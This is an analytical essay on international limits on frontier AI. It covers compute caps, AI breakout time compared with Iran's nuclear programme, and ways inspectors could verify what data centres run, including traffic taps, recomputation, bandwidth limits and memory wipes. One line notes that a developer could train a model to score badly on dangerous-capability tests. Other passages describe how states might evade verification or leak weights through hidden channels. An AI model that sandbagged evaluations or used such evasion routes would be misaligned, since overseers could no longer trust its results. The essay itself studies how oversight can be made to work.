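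The limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. States can't recall downloaded copies, but Scher and colleagues hope to prevent large modifications to them. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Everyone could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

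Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals often cite. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, later listed that figure as a ban. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue mainly for counting compute at all, because a count is objective, is already used in law, and lets states act before a model exists. Tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. They also consider memory speed and the connections between chips, but find them too complex and variable to be the main trigger.

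Aguirre intends the ban only to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. His cap of 10^27 FLOP was more than any known system had used when he wrote. He accepts that some powerful and dangerous systems would remain legal below the cap, and he would handle those through licensing and strict liability. His speed limit covers how fast a model runs after training. *A Narrow Path* sets the same cap on total FLOP but a speed limit ten times lower. Aguirre says he would endorse that plan too, though he thinks it needs more political will because it would move all frontier development into one international body.

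These numbers have also changed. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP for everyone except an international consortium, arguing that the vast majority of AI development needed far less. Within two years, Miotti supported a figure a thousand times higher. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals, including one that would reserve work above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban everything above 2.5 × 10^25.

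Proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand, so the science clearly does not determine the number. A cap just above the largest existing training run is the easiest to accept because nobody has to give up anything at first, but developers may reach it within months. Even a cap of 10^25 operations would now be severe. The European Union's AI Act uses that figure only to identify models whose developers have extra duties, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028.

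### Whether compute tracks danger

All these bans assume that a model's training compute indicates how dangerous it is. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) divides this assumption into two conditions: advanced models require large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and any model a developer can train below the limit is harmless.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for counting compute. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Compute is also easy to measure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, then decide what precautions to require based on what they find.

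Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, thinks even this relies too much on a compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her calling fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main reason is that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She also thinks regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

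Developments since 2024 have mostly strengthened Hooker's side. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that training a model to reason step by step often improves it more, per FLOP, than other post-training does. Adding all the FLOP together therefore gives equal weight to operations that improve a model by very different amounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the compute of the main training run as its example of a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning and inference now matter more.

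Inference is probably the most serious problem for a cap on training. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a rough measure of capability that counts both kinds of compute:

capability ≈ *a* × log₁₀(training FLOP) + *b* × log₁₀(inference FLOP)

If the weights *a* and *b* were equal, a model with a hundredth of the training compute could match a model trained with the full amount by using a hundred times as much inference. If *a* were twice *b*, it would need ten thousand times as much. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24, which is MIRI's limit, when it reasons at length or makes repeated attempts. None of the existing laws and rules that *Beyond Training*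 compares imposes any duty related to inference.

A government could supply the computing power for the extra inference. A thousand-token answer from a model with 100 billion parameters takes about a fifth of a second of one H100's peak output. An answer using a hundred times as much computation would take 20 seconds. At peak, a data center with 100,000 H100s could still produce 5,000 such answers every second, enough for a large campaign of software attacks. Barnett notes that if a dangerous amount of inference needs a large cluster, the agreement would already have inspectors there, though they would have to start checking what the cluster runs as well as what it trains.

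Distillation weakens Barnett's second condition. A state that already has a very capable large model can use it to train small models that have much of its ability, each with far less compute. The large model might have been trained before the treaty.

There is still a case for using compute as a proxy for capability. Developers have kept increasing the compute in their training runs about fivefold a year, at great expense, and they probably wouldn't do so if it brought no benefit. A very large run is still good evidence that a model is capable, though a model trained with little compute can no longer be assumed to be weak. Some of the published data can't show how strong the link is, because when developers don't disclose their training compute, Epoch AI has to estimate it partly from their models' benchmark scores.

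The problem is worse for a ban than for Heim and Koessler's filter. If a filter flags a harmless model, the developer loses some time on tests, and if it misses a dangerous one, regulators may catch it in other ways. A ban forbids the harmless model outright, and if a state reaches a dangerous capability below the limit, other states can't accuse it of breaking the rules.

The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, with estimates that Barnett puts between threefold and sixtyfold a year, so the usual answer is to let the limit change. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting it whenever a new model matches earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less compute. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body change it immediately for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk, after which the United States and China would both have to approve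 the change. Such revisions keep the limit closer to the amount of compute that is dangerous, but they lose some of what made a fixed figure like 150 kilotons useful, because a number that changes every year is less conspicuous and each change lets states argue again about who gives up what.

### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

A limit on individual runs also does not cover most of the computing used to develop better models. Developers carry out many experiments before the final run that produces a model. Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a minority of spending on research compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

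In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that delaying only large training runs would create a "software overhang". Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and the first run afterward would use all of them at once. Meanwhile, other countries could steal the unused methods. Lifland wants companies to limit the research itself. The aim, which Lifland calls pacing, is to delay when AI reaches any given level of capability. As a first step, companies would regularly report how they use their compute, and outside auditors would check the reports.

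In a related argument about domestic law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed that regulation should begin when a company's total annual spending on AI research, or its total compute, passes a set amount, rather than when a single model passes one.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out how the reports could work. A company would record every job run on its chips, including the chip type, the hours used and the person or customer responsible. For research jobs, it would also record the code and data. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, checking for misuse and research. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company did not count as capabilities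 research. An auditor would then verify the report.

In their example, a company without a limit spends 66 percent of its compute on capabilities research. This seems to include 2 percent that serves customers but also produces material for later training. With pacing, capabilities research falls to 20 percent and serving customers takes 51 percent. These figures are illustrative, but outsiders have begun to estimate the real ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference.

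Companies have more reason to comply with this arrangement than with a ban on large runs, because they keep all their chips and can earn money from the ones they move out of research. However, it is harder to tell which work the limit covers. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes it safer, and admit they can't define this precisely. If a developer works on making a model follow instructions more reliably, it could consider that safety research while a rival considers it capabilities research.

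Dean and Larsen also concede that the basic audit would fail if a company were under strong pressure to cheat. The company could do research on someone else's chips, or label capabilities research as something harmless. They argue that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even under such pressure. That figure comes from reasoning about possible attacks, so a real audit might do better or worse. If it means 6 percent of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 20 percent for capabilities research might be using 26 percent, which is 30 percent more than it reports.

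A percentage doesn't fix a level of capability either. Going from 66 to 20 percent cuts research compute by a factor of 3.3, but a company that acquired 3.3 times as many chips would have as much research compute as before. Pacing on its own would slow an AI race without giving states a stopping point. To get one, they would need to combine pacing with a limit on the total number of chips, or keep lowering the percentage.

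Dean and Larsen designed the reports for companies that answer to a government. They want false statements to carry legal liability, for example by making the reports part of financial disclosures. Rival states bound by a treaty have no court that both fear. The records an auditor would need also include the code and data that a leading developer most wants to keep secret. Lifland still thinks nearly any limit short of switching off the chips would require this kind of accounting, because a cheater could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips no auditor was watching.

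## How to define breakout time for AI

Breakout time is how long a state at the agreed cap would need to reach the capability that the agreement forbids. A cap on training runs, clusters or research doesn't by itself set that time. The term has an exact meaning for nuclear weapons, though most of the difficulties in applying it to AI also arise there in a milder form.

### What the nuclear measure counts

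Calculations of nuclear breakout time assume that a state uses all its centrifuges and enriched uranium to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. According to JINSA (2022), an advocacy group in Washington, the result depends on the size of the uranium stock, how enriched it already is, and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges.

"Enough for one bomb" usually means what inspectors call a significant quantity: 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA defines this as roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made, allowing for manufacturing losses. About 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent contains 25 kilograms of U-235.

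Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, so a rough estimate takes one division:

breakout time ≈ work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × yearly output of each)

Making a significant quantity from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 units, and Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, provides about 0.9 a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1s before the negotiations and held enough low-enriched uranium for half a dozen bombs. Most of the work on that uranium was already done, so a first bomb needed only about 1,500 more units, which 10,000 centrifuges could provide in two months.

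The 2015 deal allowed 5,060 working IR-1s and a stock too small for a bomb, so Iran would have had to start largely from natural uranium:

4,400 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 0.97 years

Official estimates were close to this. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*, a briefing for the US Congress, puts breakout time at two to three months before the deal and a year under it.

Jon Wolfsthal, who was on the National Security Council at the time, later explained that Washington wanted a breakout time of one year so that it would have time to organize an international response. JINSA thinks a breakout time below two months could leave the United States too little time to detect a rush to build a bomb and respond effectively.

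The IAEA plans its inspections around a similar comparison. It estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts, assuming the rest of the bomb is ready, and tries to detect a diversion in roughly that time. Its detection goals are one month for ready-to-use plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same material inside spent fuel, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal can be too slow. The agency estimates that highly enriched uranium already in metal form takes only seven to ten days to turn into bomb parts, so a well-prepared state could finish weeks before inspectors were due to detect the diversion.

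### What the year left out

Iran's one-year breakout time didn't include building a warhead and fitting it to a missile, which Iran would also have had to do to have a usable weapon. The International Crisis Group thought this would take another 6 to 18 months. US intelligence put the weaponization work at about a year but assumed that Iran could do it while enriching uranium, in which case it would have added almost no time.

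One bomb's worth of material is also a debatable endpoint. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) argues that the effective breakout time depends on how certain a state wants to be that it has a working weapon. A cautious government might wait until it had enough material for several weapons.

The estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government long thought it more likely to use secret ones. It also depended on Iran's skill at the time. State Department officials later said that a return to the deal's limits would leave Iran less than a year from having enough material for a bomb, because it had learned to run better centrifuges. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) calls breakout time a proxy that does not accurately measure Iran's weapons capability, but quotes an official who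 found the measure useful for organizing the negotiations and selling the deal politically.

### Four things an AI definition has to fix

An estimate of breakout time for AI has to specify where the defecting state starts, what it must reach, whether it works openly or in secret, and how skilled it is.

A state's starting point for breakout includes its chips, model weights and methods. A state that already has the weights of a strong permitted model may need only post-training to reach a forbidden capability, instead of a full training run. A state without a large data center has to build one first. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question how long a state would need to make chips,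 build a data center or reach a given model level from different starting capabilities.

Model weights are harder to account for than uranium because anyone with access to them can copy them. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could establish how many chips a state has declared and still be badly wrong about which model it would start from in a breakout.

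A state can break out openly or covertly. In an open breakout, it expels inspectors and uses its declared chips for forbidden training, which gives it the most computing power but warns the other parties immediately. A covert breakout uses fewer chips and takes longer, but the other parties may not notice it for months. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once, from protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts over a longer period. With AI, a state could carry out a protracted diversion by using a few percent of its declared computing power for forbidden training each week and recording the work as something else.

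A defector's skill covers its researchers, its unpublished methods and the AI systems that help with the research. It can change even if the number of chips stays the same. For example, if a company's methods leak, every state that learns them immediately gets closer to the forbidden capability.

Suppose the endpoint is a model that takes 10^26 operations to train with the best current methods. The 100,000 H100s from the earlier example could train it openly in 29 days. A hidden cluster of 10,000 would take 290 days, or about 870 if its operators used methods a third as efficient. A treaty that specified only "a breakout time of one year" could mean any of these situations.

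### Where a breakout ends

The choice of endpoint is the hardest of the four. The simplest candidate is a FLOP total. Breakout time is then the remaining operations divided by computing capacity, much as the nuclear estimate divides the remaining separative work by enrichment capacity. Inspectors can check most of the inputs, but a fixed total yields more capability each year as methods improve. After two years at the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, the capability that once took 10^26 operations would take a ninth as many, and 100,000 H100s could reach it in about three days. The time needed to reach a dangerous capability could therefore fall sharply even if breakout time to the FLOP total stayed the same.

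States could instead choose a score on a test of dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into well-defended networks without human help. This is closer to what they fear, and it would count improvements from better methods or longer reasoning. But a test measures a model that already exists, so to estimate how long a state would need to reach the score, analysts have to predict how the score rises with compute and post-training, which nobody can do reliably. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test, and a state in covert breakout wouldn't submit its model.

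The third candidate is automated AI research, meaning AI that can do most of the work of developing better AI. Once a state has this, it may move through the remaining capabilities too fast for anyone to respond, so it makes sense to end the count there. The idea has support inside the industry. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Evaluators can measure which research tasks a model completes unaided and how much faster a laboratory works with it. However, research is automated one task at a time, so two governments could disagree about whether the same laboratory had reached the endpoint. Some dangers, including help with biological weapons, might also arise before that point.

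Verification also becomes harder near this endpoint. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that inspectors can track human AI researchers because there are fairly few of them. If AI systems do the research, inspectors must find out whether anyone is running a model to do it, which may look like ordinary inference.

Governments ultimately worry about a decisive military advantage, but it is the hardest of the four to measure. It depends on the rival's defenses and on how far each army has integrated AI, as well as on the AI model itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that the breakout time depends heavily on what counts as "decisive". The paper models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it overtakes the leader after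 12 months. But if the leader waits until the pause ends at month 36 to restart, it still reaches the highest capability in the paper's model first, in month 39.6. The breakout time is therefore 12 months if any temporary lead is decisive, and there is no successful breakout if only reaching the highest capability first counts. If the two countries start equal, any secret advance creates a lead at once, so the breakout time is zero unless they agree on how large a lead must be to matter.

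One agreement can use these endpoints for different purposes. In the Iran deal, inspectors checked kilograms and centrifuges while analysts calculated the breakout time. An AI treaty could likewise limit FLOP and chips while analysts estimated the time to automated research. Inspectors would not have to measure the endpoint directly, but someone would still have to estimate how the permitted chips and models relate to it. Finke describes a similar trade-off in the conditions for raising a compute limit, where conditions that track the real risk more accurately are generally harder to verify.

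### Time to notice and time to act

Whatever the endpoint, a limit gives protection only if

breakout time > detection time + response time + margin for error

Detection time runs from the start of the breach until the other parties are confident enough to act. Response time includes agreeing on what to do, doing it, and waiting for it to take effect, so it continues after a diplomatic protest that changes nothing.

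Gan applies a version of this to a pause with a fixed end. If one country breaches the pause, the other is exposed until it has detected the breach and restarted its own program, or until the pause ends, whichever comes first. That period must be shorter than the time the breaching country needs to catch up. The catch-up time can shrink even while both countries comply, because chips accumulate during the pause. In Gan's example, it falls from 12 months to 5.7 months after two years, though neither country has trained a better model.

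For an open breakout, detection takes almost no time and the whole question is whether governments can respond fast enough. For a covert one, the detection time is uncertain, so a single number is misleading. If evidence of a breach turns up at random at an average rate of *m* findings a month, the chance of catching it within *w* months is

1 − e^(−*mw*)

In Gan's example, monitoring that produces one finding every 31 months on average is enough to deter a rival that needs 12 months to catch up, because the rival would lose so much if caught. But the chance of catching a breach within those 12 months is only 32 percent. A government worried about an irrational or desperate rival would probably want better odds. To catch 90 percent of breaches in time, it would need a finding about every five months, or six times as much monitoring. States therefore have to decide whether they want enough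 monitoring to deter a breach or enough to stop one that happens anyway.

The margin has to cover errors in the estimate of breakout time itself. If the true breakout time could be a third of the estimate, and detection and response together take a year, the estimate has to be at least three years.

### Stopping two or three years short

A proposal posted online in September 2026 would base an entire AI pause on this calculation. States would limit how capable models may be, rather than choose a FLOP figure. They would set the limit so that a skilled, well-funded team starting from the most capable permitted model would still need two to three years to build AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. The period is this long because the estimate could be badly wrong. If an estimated three years turned out to be one, states would still have some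 time to react.

The permitted level could also go down. If someone published a method that made training 20 percent more efficient, the body in charge might order developers to delete their best model and return to the previous one. States could trade model capability for chips, since a weaker permitted model with twice as many chips might give the same breakout time. Under the proposal, the first step would be to destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

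Setting the limit by breakout time is more sensible than looking for the highest level that is safe in itself, because a model can be harmless and still leave a defector only weeks from a dangerous one. But the target may be out of reach on the proposal's own assumptions. These are that full self-improvement is one to two years away at the current pace, and that the best models with publicly downloadable weights are only six to eight months behind the leading ones. States can't recall those copies, so deleting every closed model would move the starting point back by eight months at most. Breakout time would then be roughly 18 to 32 months if development continued at the same speed. Making it longer would require limits on chips and research.

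Deleting a model is also harder to confirm than removing enriched uranium. Iran could dilute its uranium or ship it abroad while inspectors watched, and they could weigh what was left. Inspectors can watch a company erase one copy of a model but can't show that no other copy exists. The researchers who trained the model would also still know how to train another.

### Whether the last stretch is the quickest

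The proposal's main argument for stopping early is that AI speeds up its own development, so going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to dangerous capabilities takes less time than going from 60 to 80. It contrasts this with uranium, where producing the second half of a bomb's material takes as much work as the first. That is true of the quantity of uranium but not of its enrichment. Nearly three-quarters of the separative work for weapons-grade uranium is done by the time it reaches 3.67 percent enrichment, the limit in the Iran deal, and about 99 percent is done by 60 percent. Because the last stretch was quick, the deal's negotiators also had to set a limit far below the dangerous level.

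In Gan's model, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating the engineering work of machine learning to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of the capability scale between those points takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. To keep a full-speed developer a year from the end of the scale, states would have to stop it only a tenth of the way along.

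But this result follows partly from the model's assumption that research is ten times as fast at the end as at the start for the same compute. Without that speed-up, and with the total kept at 18 months, the first half takes about 11 months and the second about 7. The second half is still faster because the stock of chips keeps growing, which a freeze on chips would prevent.

The real speed-up could be smaller, because experiments need chip time however clever the researcher is, and the remaining problems may be harder than the solved ones. "80 percent of the way" also has no natural unit in AI, so a different scale could make the same progress look steady. The argument doesn't establish how fast the remaining progress would be, but it is a good reason not to estimate breakout time by assuming the pace of the past few years will continue, particularly if a defector would start with AI systems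 that already do much of the research.

### An endpoint nobody has measured

The main objection is that AI has no equivalent of the "significant quantity" of nuclear material, because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. An estimate of AI breakout time would therefore depend on two forecasts, how much training is dangerous and how long a state would take to complete it, and a state that disliked the result could dispute both.

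One reply is that negotiators can agree on a conservative endpoint without knowing the true one. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is also partly a convention. The agency doesn't present it as the least material that could explode, and JINSA uses 20 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium where the IAEA's figure implies about 28. Inspectors have still used the IAEA's figure for decades. States could measure breakout time up to an early sign of danger, such as a model that completes a specified set of AI research tasks unaided, and accept that this might be well short of a catastrophe.

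The reply shows that an agreed endpoint is possible, but a cautious one requires states to give up much more in AI than in the nuclear case. Lowering the figure from 28 kilograms to 20 hardly affects a country's power stations. The lowest of the proposed AI caps would forbid work that companies and hospitals want, so a government that doubts the danger will see a conservative endpoint as a request to give up valuable work as a precaution.

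Breakout time can still be used to compare limits when the endpoint is disputed. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* makes this case for nuclear breakout time, which it describes as oversimplified but "usefully quantitative". If two governments disagree about whether the danger begins at 10^26 or 10^27 operations, they can still agree that halving the number of chips doubles the time needed to reach either. They would need more than this comparison to agree on a chip limit, because a cluster that needs 290 days to reach 10^26 operations would need about eight years to reach 10^27.

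## Checking what declared data centers are running

Most of the proposed limits would let a state keep using its declared chips, and other states would want to know what those chips were running. The chips' owner can switch them between serving customers and training models by loading different software. Inspectors have to rule out forbidden training in data centers that also run legal workloads, without obtaining model weights, training methods, customers' conversations or information about military work done there.

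### What a visit can settle

Inspectors on site can count chips, and sampling makes this quick. Suppose a state has declared 100,000 chips in one data center and 1 percent of them are missing. If inspectors ask to see *k* chips, picked at random by serial number, they will find at least one gap with probability

1 − 0.99^*k*

which passes 95 percent at *k* = 300. Inspectors can also follow cables. Large training runs depend on a second network, much faster than the one that carries customers' requests, through which racks of chips combine their results after every step. Anyone with a wiring plan and a flashlight can see whether it is connected.

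Switched-off chips are the easiest to check. At full load, 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, so an electricity meter shows whether they are running. But the meter alone is too coarse for a strict limit. A reading of 1 percent of full load could come from lights and pumps, or from 1,000 working chips, which would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about a month. Inspectors would also want to seal the power feeds or remove the chips.

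A visit can't establish what a running chip is computing. The owner could show inspectors the software, but they would have to trust that the chip is running what they are shown, and the software is one of the owner's main secrets. Inspectors can't trust the hardware either. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, treats every chip made outside a country's borders as untrusted by that country, even after inspection. Researchers have built sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical doping of the silicon, which leaves the circuit layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to find with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's scheme, guards and cameras continuously watch who enters, what they touch and how the monitoring equipment is wired. Inspectors randomly sample the simpler parts, such as optical splitters, which have no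 logic that could hide anything.

### Records of declared training

Any cap above zero leaves some training legal, so inspectors also need to confirm that a declared run was the size its developer reported. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes an early way to do this.

In Shavit's scheme, each chip occasionally logs a hash of the weights in its memory. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the data changes and can't be used to recover the data. Inspectors later read the logs from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to match each hash to a documented training run, with the data, the settings and a series of saved copies of the weights. The inspectors then pick two saved copies and repeat the training between them on computers that both sides trust. If the record is accurate, this produces the second copy.

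A big run is hard to hide from this kind of sampling because it occupies so many chips. If one run used 10,000 of a country's million chips, a sample of 300 chips' logs would again have a 95 percent chance of including at least one from the run, provided each log covered the weeks when the run took place. Repeating the training takes more computation than checking logs. If a developer divides a run of 10^26 operations into 10,000 stretches, repeating 300 of them takes 3 × 10^24 operations, or about three months' work for 1,000 H100s. Shorter stretches take less computation to repeat, but the developer has to save more copies of the model. A trillion-parameter model in training takes up about 14 terabytes, so 10,000 copies fill 140 petabytes.

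The checking computers take in the weights and data and output only a verdict, so little leaks if those computers are secure. But rival states have no computers that both trust, and data center owners can alter any log that today's chips keep.

### Recomputing a sample of the traffic

Newer designs record traffic at the cables, so they work with hardware that is already installed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable carrying data between an AI cluster and the outside world. The tap hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the owner stores the traffic itself.

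In Cankaya's working draft, the inspectors then choose some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to deliver the matching data to a sealed checking facility inside its own data center. Computers there load the declared model, give it the recorded requests and compare its answers with the recorded ones. An owner who can't produce data that matches the hash fails the test. If the data match but the answers differ, the owner may have run a different model, or the equipment may have malfunctioned, and the two sides have to investigate.

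The number of checks depends on how small a falsehood the inspectors want to catch. It doesn't depend on how much traffic there is. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Cankaya and colleagues use this formula to calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in a thousand.

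A small checking server can therefore be enough. The trillion-parameter model described earlier needs two seconds of an H100's peak output to produce a thousand-token answer, so 100,000 H100s could produce at most 4.3 billion such answers a day. Recomputing 3,200 of them takes 6,400 chip-seconds at peak speed. About 25 H100s have enough memory to hold the model, and they would finish in under an hour even at a tenth of that speed.

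One false record in a thousand may still be too many. At 40 percent of peak, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year, and a thousandth of that is more than 10^24. Repeating the checks every day allows inspectors to catch much smaller amounts of cheating. After a year of 3,200 checks a day, they would have a 95 percent chance of having caught an owner who falsified about 2.6 records in a million. If every record stands for the same amount of work, those false records would hide about 3 × 10^21 operations, well below the strictest proposed cap. Inspectors would detect a large breach within a day or two, long before these chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations.

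The arithmetic assumes that all computation leaves a record and that false records can be recognized, but neither assumption is quite true. The taps are on the cables leaving the cluster, so hidden work whose results stay inside leaves nothing to check. Cankaya and colleagues designed their device to stop those results from getting out, and they leave detecting the hidden work to other methods, such as accounting for how busy the chips are.

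False records can also be hard to recognize, because the same model given the same input doesn't always produce exactly the same output. Chips round their numbers, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. A checker therefore has to tolerate small differences, and an owner could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity of this hidden channel at about 0.1 bits per token. For a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips, that is 40 megabits a second in the worst case, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that gives identical results every time would nearly eliminate the channel, and DeepSeek has released such software, reportedly with little loss of speed.

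The owner, by contrast, worries that the inspectors will use their tap to spy. Cankaya and colleagues address this by splitting the optical fiber that carries the hashes, so that the owner receives a copy of everything the inspectors receive and can recompute it. The splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope. The owner's own equipment also re-sends the signal on a fixed schedule, in case the tap is hiding messages in the signal's timing. A malicious checking computer could still leak a small amount of information, one bit for each false fault it reported, so the two sides would agree on how many faults to tolerate.

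Cankaya aims for the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. When Cankaya and colleagues published the tap design in June 2026, they had simulated parts of it but had not yet built the device.

### Slowing the links between racks

A cruder method is to restrict the data center's network so that it is poorly suited to training. Chips that train a model together have to exchange their proposed adjustments to its parameters after every step. For a trillion parameters at one byte each, that is a terabyte, which takes two and a half seconds over a fast connection of 400 gigabytes a second. Serving text needs much less bandwidth. A rack of 100 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second sends out under a megabyte a second. If inspectors disconnected the fast network and limited each rack to 10 megabytes a second, customers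 would notice little, but one exchange of adjustments between racks would take 28 hours.

Inspectors can check such a limit with a simple device that measures how much data flows without reading it, so the device reveals almost nothing. The limit would slow text services a little. Services that generate or analyze video need far more bandwidth, and a limit high enough for them would restrict training less.

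Low-communication training is the weak point of a bandwidth limit. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model, and the groups combine their copies only occasionally. Researchers developed these methods mostly to train models across distant sites, and in published tests the methods have cut communication by a factor of a hundred or more. Those tests used models well below the frontier and a few dozen copies at most, whereas a large data center has thousands of racks. It is therefore uncertain how much a bandwidth limit would slow a determined state, and the limit would become less effective as the methods improve. It would also slow reinforcement learning less than the main training run, because much of reinforcement learning is inference.

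*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from the company Lucid Computing, combines the bandwidth limit with a rule that chips must sit in "pods" of restricted size. The design aims either to prevent frontier training or to make it too expensive to be worthwhile for a model ten times the size of today's largest. The expense might well stop a company, but a government that expected a decisive advantage would care less about it. Slowing a forbidden run is also weaker than stopping it, because the delay helps only if inspectors notice the run before it finishes. Lucid Computing presents the design as a first stage, with taps and recomputation to follow.

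### Erasing memory and proving it

A hidden training run has to store its half-finished model somewhere. If inspectors could make the owner regularly erase every chip and disk in a rack and then reload only approved models, a forbidden model would never get far in its training. With links limited to 10 megabytes a second, reloading a terabyte of hidden weights after each wipe would take more than a day.

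It is difficult to prove that memory has been erased on a machine the inspectors don't trust. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes the engineering company's experiments with one solution. The inspectors send a short starting number, from which the machine has to calculate enough random-looking data to fill its entire memory. They then ask for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allow about a millisecond for each reply. The tested processor could perform about 41,000 steps of the calculation in that time, but the data are constructed so that recalculating a missing piece takes at least 65,536. A machine that answers in time must therefore have stored the data, which leaves no room for anything else. All the memory has to be filled at once, because otherwise the owner could move a hidden model from one part to another.

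Amodo Design first erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a playing card, along with an attached disk. It then timed the method on a server with H200s, a successor to the H100, and scaled the results up to one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system. It estimated that erasure would take 43 minutes for the working memory alone and more than 24 hours with disks included. The longer estimate is based on a single one-terabyte disk, which averaged about 168 megabytes a second over a full write, although its maker advertised 4,000. A GB200 system has about 15 terabytes of disk storage. Writing to several disks in parallel might be faster, and a data center could keep its disks outside the racks. Amodo Design expects less than a gibibyte to remain unerased, mainly for the basic software the machine needs to run.

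A 43-minute wipe would take up 0.4 percent of a machine's time if done weekly and 3 percent if done daily. Either loss is tolerable, but wipes may need to be more frequent. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an analysis posted online, concludes that wipes would have to come every few minutes to slow training reliably by themselves, because a developer might work with smaller pieces of a model. That is impossible if each wipe takes 43 minutes. One clear advantage of wipes over recomputation is that inspectors see only random numbers, so they learn nothing about the owner's work.

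### Proofs that reveal only the answer

A zero-knowledge proof would let an owner convince inspectors that a particular model produced a particular output without showing them the model. The owner first publishes a hash of the weights. The inspectors then pick an output, and the owner supplies a proof that weights with this hash produce that output from the recorded input. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer, so inspectors don't need a sealed facility or a machine that both sides trust.

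One experimenter who tried the proof method on tiny models found that proving a single output token took more than a million times as long as producing it. Sampling makes the method more practical, because only some tokens need proofs. An owner that sets aside 0.1 percent of its computing for proofs can prove about one token in a billion. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, generates a billion tokens every five seconds. If one token in a thousand were false, inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of checking at least one false token within about four hours.

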